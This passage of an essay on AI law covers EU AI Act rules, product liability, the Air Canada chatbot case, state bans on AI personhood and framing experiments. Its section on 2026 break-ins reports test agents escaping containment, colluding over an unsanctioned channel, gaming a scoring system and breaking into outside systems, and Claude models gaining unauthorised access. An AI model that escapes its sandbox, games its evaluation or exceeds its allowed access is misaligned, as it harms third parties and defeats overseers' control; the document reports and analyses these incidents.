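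The test for systemic risk fits the comparison with banks less well. Bank supervisors look at a bank's size, its connections with others and how easily another bank could take over its work. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. This threshold doesn't account for how many people or businesses depend on the model, so it covers a huge model that nobody uses but may exclude a smaller one used in a thousand hospitals.

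The Spanish draft included a measure closer to banking regulation. It presumed that a model had a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union could use it. In the final Act, that figure is only one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. Legislators also did not borrow the main remedy from banking, which is to make important banks hold extra capital against losses. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they do not have to set money aside for anyone they harm.

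The threshold for the rules mattered more than the name given to the models. The Spanish draft set it at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's order four weeks earlier. That would probably have covered no existing model, while 10^25 covered GPT-4. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that, just before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach to these models. France and Germany had young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and rules that applied in full only to the largest models would mostly burden their American competitors.

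### Two beliefs in one law

Boine argues that the Act joins two beliefs about what AI is. The first came from the scandals of 2016 to 2020, when "AI" mostly meant software that made or influenced decisions about people. Boine writes that the Act's list of high-risk uses reads "like a catalogue of the algorithmic scandals". Amazon built a recruitment tool that learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The Dutch tax authority's software wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefit cheats, and many fell into debt repaying childcare money.

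The second belief came from researchers who worried about AI that could match or exceed people at everything. They relied on the scaling laws OpenAI researchers described in 2020, under which a language model's performance improves predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. If more computing power makes a model more capable, and a more capable model is more dangerous, then regulators can use computing power as a measure of danger. Boine says legislators consulted these researchers when they needed rules for general-purpose models quickly.

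Boine calls the two beliefs "incompatible" in the introduction but later concedes that they are "not necessarily incompatible". The articles of the Act support the concession. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, and neither duty depends on a belief in superhuman AI. They must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. The rules for general-purpose models were partly designed to help these companies, such as a firm selling hiring software, meet the older requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's explanation of systemic risk also covers both sets of worries, listing harmful bias and discrimination alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

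Scandals explain only some of the high-risk uses. They account well for hiring, policing and public benefits, but the Act also covers AI in lifts, toys and machinery because European law already covered those products.

Boine's argument is strongest on the threshold, which makes little sense without a belief in scaling. The Parliament's position of June 2023 put the same duties on every foundation model. The Spanish draft was the one with two levels, so Boine is wrong to suggest that the Parliament introduced the threshold. The threshold's reliance on scaling soon proved to be a weakness. The model underneath DeepSeek's R1, for instance, was trained with only about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold. The drafters had allowed for such cases. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk or change the threshold, and a developer can argue that a larger model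 poses no such risk.

Boine also points to a danger that neither belief covers. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI are meant to feel like friends, and a 14-year-old boy took his own life after forming a romantic attachment to one of its characters. Such a product may need far less computing power than the threshold, and companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act still bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, including those due to age, and requires that users be told they are talking to a machine. But nobody has to check a companion chatbot before teenagers start using it, and a regulator using either ban has to show that the system distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

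The Parliament had noticed this danger in 2017. In the resolution that proposed electronic persons, it also asked for special attention to emotional connections between people and robots, particularly for children, the elderly and people with disabilities. Legislators who thought of robots as something like persons could easily imagine a child becoming attached to one. Those who later thought of AI as products with purposes paid less attention to such attachments. Still, the resolution would have needed rewriting to cover Character.AI, because it defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", which a chatbot lacks.

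### Who pays for the broken hip

The Union answered the liability question of 2017 by changing the law on defective products. A directive adopted in October 2024 replaces the one from 1985 and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product.

The old man with the broken hip would have a much better case under the new rules. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence about the robot. If the technology made a defect excessively difficult to prove, he could instead show that one was likely. The court could then presume the defect, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it. Judges must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software it still controls. The manufacturer could therefore no longer safely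 rely on the defence that the robot learned the habit later, even though the rules do not make the robot a legal person.

The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could help the family of a teenager harmed by a companion chatbot. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for such claims in September 2022. It would have given people who had to prove fault access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by biased software still has to rely on existing discrimination law and national rules on fault.

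### The delays of 2026

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed them. The rules will now apply to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

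The European Union's official reasons for the changes were late standards, late guidance and member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. These reasons follow from the choice of product law, because conformity checks cannot work properly until somebody has written the standards and appointed the people who apply them. Industry had also complained about the cost, and the Commission had presented the Omnibus as a way to reduce burdens on business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only given itself more time.

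Some of the changes treat AI even more like a product. AI in machinery will mostly come under the machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software that merely makes a machine more convenient does not qualify. This test gives even more weight to the provider's own description of the software.

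A new ban in the Act relies less on intended purpose. From December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban covers "nudification" apps built for this and any other system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and whose provider has not taken adequate precautions. A company selling a general image generator cannot avoid the ban by saying that it intended the program for harmless uses, though almost the same argument would have worked under the Slovenian draft of 2021.

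National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause, since many other deadlines did not change. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models last, but those duties have applied since August 2025, earlier than most of the rules in the original proposal. The Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers in August 2026.

Hiring software, one of the uses the Commission had in mind from the beginning, will not have to pass its first conformity assessment until December 2027 at the earliest. A version already on sale by then can stay on the market without one until its provider significantly changes the design. For versions intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

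## AI systems as agents, 2023 to 2026

Under European product law, a company is expected to state what its software is for. While legislators were finishing the AI Act, companies began building what they called agents, systems that work out their own steps towards whatever goal a user types in. The word "agent" has three common meanings, and people debating AI often switch between them without noticing.

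In computer science textbooks, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so even a thermostat is an agent. In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. In everyday speech, the word suggests a being with its own aims, whom people can praise or blame.

If a program books a traveller a flight to the wrong Birmingham, the textbook meaning of "agent" leaves open who should pay. The legal meaning points to the person or company the program was acting for. The everyday meaning suggests that the program itself did something wrong, which would shift blame away from everyone who built, sold or used it.

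### Tools that could make contracts

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model commercial statute for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". Engineers now use "AI agent" in a similar sense.

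The drafters wanted to make online trade legally safe. One of their examples was an imaginary bookshop, Bookseller.com, whose machine takes and confirms orders that no employee reads. Under the Act, a machine's actions bind whoever uses it, so the shop cannot escape a sale by arguing that it never agreed because its staff never saw the order.

The reason, according to an official comment, is that an electronic agent employed by a person "is a tool of that person", and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". In one way this is stricter on businesses than ordinary agency law, which sometimes lets a principal escape a deal when a human agent has exceeded their authority. A business can't use that defence for a tool, which has no authority to exceed. Customers can also sue a human agent, whereas the Act's definition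 of a "person" includes individuals, companies and public bodies but no machines.

The drafters thought that AI might produce agents "with the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically" while the Act was still in use, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* applies the Act to present-day AI agents and notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Whitaker's *ESIGN & the UETA* (2001) shows that Congress copied the definition almost unchanged into its own law on electronic signatures.

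Here the drafters gave the comparison with a tool as their reason for a rule, which is unusually direct evidence that a metaphor mattered. But judges had reached the same result decades earlier. In 1972 an American appeal court held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault" (quoted in Sookman 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). Shops and banks also needed automated sales to be binding, however people described the machines.

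### From the laboratory to the sales pitch

Researchers had used "agent" in the textbook sense for decades before customers encountered the term. In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, a programmer released AutoGPT, free software that let the model break a goal into smaller tasks and attempt them one by one, though it often got stuck. That December, an OpenAI paper on governing "agentic AI systems" treated the ability to pursue goals without close supervision as a matter of degree. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser.

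Altman's language changed along with the products. In May 2023 he told senators that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature". In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The systems had become more capable of working alone, but his audience had also changed. A senator considering regulation may find it reassuring to hear AI called a tool, while a business customer will probably pay more for something that replaces a worker's labour.

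A company can use the word "agent" for what LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni call "glosslighting", by advertising in the everyday sense and retreating to the textbook one. More unusually, Air Canada used the word's legal meaning to argue for a conclusion that only the everyday meaning could support.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown, but its answer linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on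 a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that there was no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was right and another wrong.

According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Sookman's summary attributes the separate-entity claim to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of the airline's argument.

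Air Canada's argument was remarkable partly because companies are generally liable for what their agents tell customers on the job. If the chatbot was the airline's agent in this legal sense, the airline should have lost. It could win only if the chatbot was an agent in the everyday sense, able to take the blame itself. Rivers needed neither meaning, because he treated the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website", no different from a page of text.

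Moffatt v. Air Canada is the best-known ruling on AI that speaks for a company, but it is weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, an employee argued the airline's side, and Air Canada supplied no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Sookman wishes the decision had explained more fully why the airline was negligent. A company with better lawyers might describe how it trained and tested its chatbot and argue that it had been careful even though the answer was wrong. The chatbot may also have been an ordinary scripted program. Sookman cites a report that Air Canada had not used AI to develop it, and Moffatt consulted it 19 days before ChatGPT came out.

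### No more rights than a hammer

Some American legislators have proposed laws against treating AI systems as legal persons that can bear responsibility. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports such bills in 12 states since 2022. Four became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

The first of these laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" (*Idaho Legislation*). Its supporters mainly opposed campaigns for legal rights for animals and natural features such as rivers, and AI Frontiers describes AI as "almost an afterthought" in the early bills. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list, which legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied. The Washington bill put AI alongside weather and astronomical objects (*Legislating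 AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The bill's sponsor introduced it three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights.

AI mattered more in North Dakota, which passed its ban in April 2023. The sponsor, Cole Christensen, told Bloomberg Law that AI had expanded over the past year in a way nobody could have anticipated (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). Since 2025, most of the new bills have been mainly about AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, including companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run a chatbot for office. The bill became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation. Under the law, "person" in Tennessee's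 statutes does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

Other bills go further. Missouri's would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities", and Wisconsin's would have barred them from marrying. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, defends it on religious grounds, saying that only humans bear the image of God. He told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules by its December deadline.

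The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, calls AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). He said that a company running self-driving cars might blame a crash on the technology, and that his bill would prevent this (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). Oklahoma's House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Concern about shifting blame to AI crosses party lines. In Kentucky, the Democrat Adrielle Camuel wants to stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

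These laws guard against a remote possibility. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personality. The bans also do less for victims than Maynard suggests. Declaring that a car's software is not a person removes one possible defendant, but an injured pedestrian must still prove that the company was careless or that the car was defective. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on the bills, makes a similar objection and adds that a ban on personhood will not stop a child from becoming attached to a chatbot. California's AB 316 addresses blame more directly by barring the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

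Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly so that the law can hold them to account. The threat of losing money or computing power might make a system obey the law if it needs them to reach its goals. Their proposal is meant to change how a system behaves, unlike the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons, which aimed to compensate victims. AI Frontiers takes the idea seriously but also lists dangers. A capable system could use property rights to accumulate wealth and power, and a company could create thousands of copies of a system that had the right to vote.

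The Regulatory Review objects mainly to the bans' permanence. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the bills has an expiry date or requires a review as the science develops. A ten-year ban would still stop companies from shifting blame onto their software while it lasted.

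Events led to law more plainly with companion chatbots than with the personhood bans. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Families' lawsuits over such deaths had drawn wide attention before California passed its companion chatbot law in October 2025. That law requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York enacted stricter rules in October 2026. They prohibit a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul giving "too many tragic incidents" as her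 reason. These laws directly regulate anthropomorphic language and design by restricting how human a company may make its product seem. McQue also found technology companies trying to draft the rules in ways that exempt some of their main products.

### The break-ins of 2026

Officials were writing about agents before any agent had caused a major public incident. In January 2026 Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for "agentic AI" that advised organisations to limit what an agent can access, require human approval at important points and keep people accountable for the results. The same month the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents. It was concerned about outsiders who hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and about models that pursue the wrong objective without being attacked. In February the center started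 a programme to develop standards for agents.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing for cybersecurity skills had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early explanation that the agents had wanted to steal the test answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, called on companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

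METR and the safety research group Redwood Research then investigated the break-in, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had placed about 1,200 agents in separate environments, but they communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. METR concluded that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers.

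Other laboratories examined their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 9 September the company added a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million found no further cases.

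In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It therefore treated the incidents as more than a human mistake with a tool. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

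California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This was the first major official action against a company over the break-ins.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his outline of a frontier AI law, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham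 wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

### Preparation or pressure

The order of events suggests that talk about agents had a modest influence. It helped to produce guidance before the break-ins, and some of that guidance addressed the right risks. A request for advice in January mentioned models pursuing the wrong objective, which describes the events of July quite well. But the guidance was voluntary and did not prevent the break-ins. The lawsuit and Burnham's appeal came only afterwards.

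An older incident suggests that officials would have reacted to the break-ins even if nobody had thought of the software as an agent. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread through thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks the Pentagon had funded a permanent emergency response team, and a jury later convicted Morris.

Morris, however, had written his program to spread, whereas nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor who looked only for the person who gave the order would find no one. Viewing the system as an agent that pursues a goal by unexpected means gives investigators a reason to look at how the company trained, tested and contained it. METR's question about the agents' motives also helps in choosing a fix. Better protection for the answer key might have been enough if the agents had wanted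 the answers, but if they were trying to find out how the scoring worked, the company also has to ask why its training produced systems that would go so far for a score.

Burnham's appeal is harder to attribute to the break-ins, because laboratories and campaigners had been warning for years about the danger he described, a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. His emphasis on control assumes that a machine can keep acting after people stop directing it, and by November there were several public examples of this. It doesn't depend on the everyday meaning of "agent", since a driver can also lose control of a car.

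### Describing the machine without hiding the company

Critics of agent language think it draws attention away from human choices. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), published two months before OpenAI's disclosure, argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between producing an output and choosing to act on it. People choose the training data, the objective, the threshold and where an organisation uses the system. Readers told only that "the system decided" may not ask who made those choices.

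The Brookings article recommends that legislators write "classify", "score" or "rank" for what software does, and keep "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could specify which contractor uses a face-matching program, who trained it and how close a match it must find. The advice is practical as well as moral, because an inspector can test whether a program meets an error limit but not whether it "recognises" somebody. The article accepts that "agent" has a legitimate technical meaning, but objects when marketers and officials use the word more loosely.

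In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make the opposite complaint, that the law is wrong to treat advanced AI systems as tools when such systems increasingly work as actors. They want policymakers to consider some AI systems a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This classification is based on what the systems do and doesn't require them to be conscious or have legal personality. They argue that rules for products or platforms don't account for the power of systems that screen job applicants, approve loans and direct flows of information with little human involvement.

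Those examples are open to the Brookings objection. A bank chose to let software approve its loans, and calling the software an actor makes the bank's choice less visible. The July break-ins, which happened after both pieces appeared, are a better example for Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues. A reporter following the Brookings advice might write that OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models in an environment that failed to contain them. That sentence is accurate and names the company, but it omits that the agents worked together and attacked a target nobody had given them, which is what a regulator most needs to know to prevent a repeat. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" includes both the company and the behaviour in fewer words.

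The harm that critics fear depends on whether people excuse the company when they read about an agent. Evidence on the public's reactions is mixed. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) found that describing an AI as autonomous made people feel more threatened but did not change the policies they preferred. Officials and tribunals have so far treated companies as responsible. The Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay, and Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to children and deception of adults. California's suit in November also names the company as the defendant, although the attack it concerns is the strongest example yet of software acting on its own.

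Agent language may even help California. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable, and a company that markets its systems as able to work without supervision will find it awkward to say it did not expect them to act independently. If AB 316 applies to the suit, OpenAI cannot blame its agents, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. California could answer that a federal agency had publicly asked six months earlier about agents pursuing the wrong objective.

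## What experiments and time series show about metaphors and lawmakers

Critics of agent language assume that saying a system "decided" something changes whom readers blame. Researchers have begun to test assumptions like this, mostly on members of the public and occasionally on legislators. Most of their studies test the effects of frames, such as ethics or economic growth, rather than single metaphors like the parrot or the arms race. The experiments also measure only brief exposure. People have been hearing about electronic brains for eighty years, and researchers can't test the effect of that experimentally because they can't create a comparison group that grows up without the phrase.

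### Changing the words and keeping the facts

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of anthropomorphic language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about language models and about systems that recommend films and products, and edited each into two versions. In one passage, what nobody fully understands is how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the anthropomorphic version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. To make language less anthropomorphic, they either replaced verbs that suggest human activity, so that a model "produces" text instead of "crafting" it, or rewrote sentences to describe people using the AI instead of the AI acting by itself.

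Americans with no training in computer science answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, took a comprehension test and then answered more questions. The 815 whose responses counted gave their views on who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Ninety-seven of them read a different set of articles about catastrophic dangers, including a passage comparing AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons.

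The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Readers of the human-sounding texts did not shift responsibility away from developers, the effect that critics of such language fear most. The alarming articles did change some views. On five-point scales, readers' opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32.

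Hou and colleagues based these conclusions on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the wording has an effect, divided by their probability if it has none, or the inverse. The method suits this question well because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish "no effect" from "too few participants to tell". When the outcome was fear of losing control, the combined data were about seven times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 88 per cent. The researchers treated any ratio below three, in either direction, as inconclusive.

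But the calculation depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of about an eighth of the width of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from a change of verbs. Under this assumption, for the texts about language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on 7 of the 13 measures. When the researchers halved the expected size as a check, it favoured no effect on only 2, and the other 11 were inconclusive. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that anthropomorphic wording moves opinion by half a point in one sitting, but it can't rule out a tenth of a point. Hou and colleagues accept that even small effects could matter when they reach very large audiences.

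Some results remained inconclusive even under the original assumption, including those on whether human-sounding descriptions of language models make people fear losing control, which is the question that most interests safety campaigners.

Hou and colleagues tested the alarming articles by comparing readers' answers before and after reading, without a separate control group, and found clear changes on only 2 of the 13 measures. The other four groups provide a partial comparison, and their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing moved slightly in the opposite direction. The alarming articles may well have also made their readers more afraid of losing control, although the before-and-after test was inconclusive. Average agreement with the statements about losing control fell in every group because the second survey used stronger statements, including one that people might be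 unable to turn advanced systems off. But agreement fell by only 0.14 points among readers of the alarming articles, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups.

The verbs may have mattered so little because participants had had years to form a picture of AI, while the whole task took them an average of 38 minutes. Nearly nine in ten had already used a chatbot. Pauketat and colleagues had earlier found that describing an AI as autonomous made people feel more threatened but didn't change the policies they preferred.

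### Echoes, amplifiers and appeals to justice

A metaphor that explains something might have more effect than a human-sounding verb. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on language, looked for metaphors that would help people understand bias in AI. In early interviews, its researchers tried comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, the plot of a film, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood. They then tested 32 short texts, only some of them metaphors, in three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute published the results in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

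The institute divides its frames into four types: explanations, metaphors, values and issue frames, which define what the problem is about, such as the power of large companies. It published these results for the metaphors, as percentage changes compared with people who had read nothing:

| Text | Belief measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (marginal) |
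| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

The echo metaphor had a clear effect only when the text also said that powerful people have a lot of control and everyone else has very little, which suggests that the claim about power had more effect than the comparison with sound. Plain explanations worked about as well as the metaphors. Describing the people who choose the data, design the system and interpret its results reduced the belief that AI does not need humans by roughly 4 to 6 per cent, depending on the version. The largest change in the published results, about 7 per cent, came from a text explaining that AI is only as good as the data it learns from.

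The appeals to values were separate texts on fairness, rights and justice, each of which began with a principle and then applied it to AI. The justice text opened with the idea that everyone must be treated impartially. The institute recommends this text and reports that it helped people see how biased AI harms marginalised communities. It gives no figure, however, so readers cannot compare the text's effect with those of the echo and amplifier metaphors.

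The published results also leave out support for policies, although the researchers asked about ten proposals in the second survey, including a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, annual checks for bias and a new federal commission. The graphs cover only what people understood about bias and human involvement. The institute writes that changing how an issue is framed can "dramatically affect" policy support, but this experiment provides no evidence that calling AI an amplifier wins support for any law.

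The evidence for changes in understanding may also be weaker than it looks. The control group read nothing, so any text explaining that biased data lead to biased results might have had a similar effect without a metaphor. The institute published only the figures that support its recommendations. If its researchers compared all 32 texts with the control group on each of the five sets of questions, they made 160 comparisons, and about eight would appear statistically significant by the usual standard through chance alone, even if no text had any effect.

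In the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups and interviews, some participants began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The institute reports that telling them AI has no consciousness seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as something people could control. The institute counts this as a success, because it wanted to turn the conversation from distant catastrophe to present injustice. But the reassurance rests on a bad inference, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a goal its makers never intended, as Wiener explained in 1960.

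### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

FrameWorks' wish to set aside fears of a takeover reflects a wider worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In a June 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

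In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments to test whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. The 10,800 participants were mostly American and the rest British. Depending on their group, they read five headlines with short introductions that warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or promoted AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

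The warnings of catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The warnings did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did.

One result suggested that extinction headlines distracted readers from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop. In every group of that experiment, including the readers of extinction headlines, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.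 Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A person can rate both kinds of risk as very serious, but a committee can't use the same afternoon to discuss both biological weapons and hiring software. An experiment on distraction in politics would have to make participants divide a fixed budget or number of hearings between the two.

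The official record since 2023 is mixed, but on balance counts against the strong version of the claim. President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as the most powerful models. In the six months after the statement on extinction, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit fits the critics' view better, since three of its four discussions of risk mainly concerned catastrophic dangers. The British organisers replied that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation.

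Britain's decision in 2025 that its AI institute would not focus on bias is doubtful evidence that extinction warnings distract politicians from bias. The government dropped "safety" from the institute's name at the same time, and politicians can drop a subject without another danger to replace it.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

The researchers chose the words in all these experiments, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to supply their own in *From tools to thieves*, the study mentioned earlier in which Americans' comparisons shifted from machines towards people. "Thief" appears in the paper's title and in summaries of it, but it was the rarest of the 20 main metaphors, with 57 of nearly 12,000 responses. "Tool" and "brain" each accounted for about 10 per cent, "search engine" for 9, and "assistant" and "robot" for 8 each, so "brain" was still near the top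 77 years after the first headlines about ENIAC.

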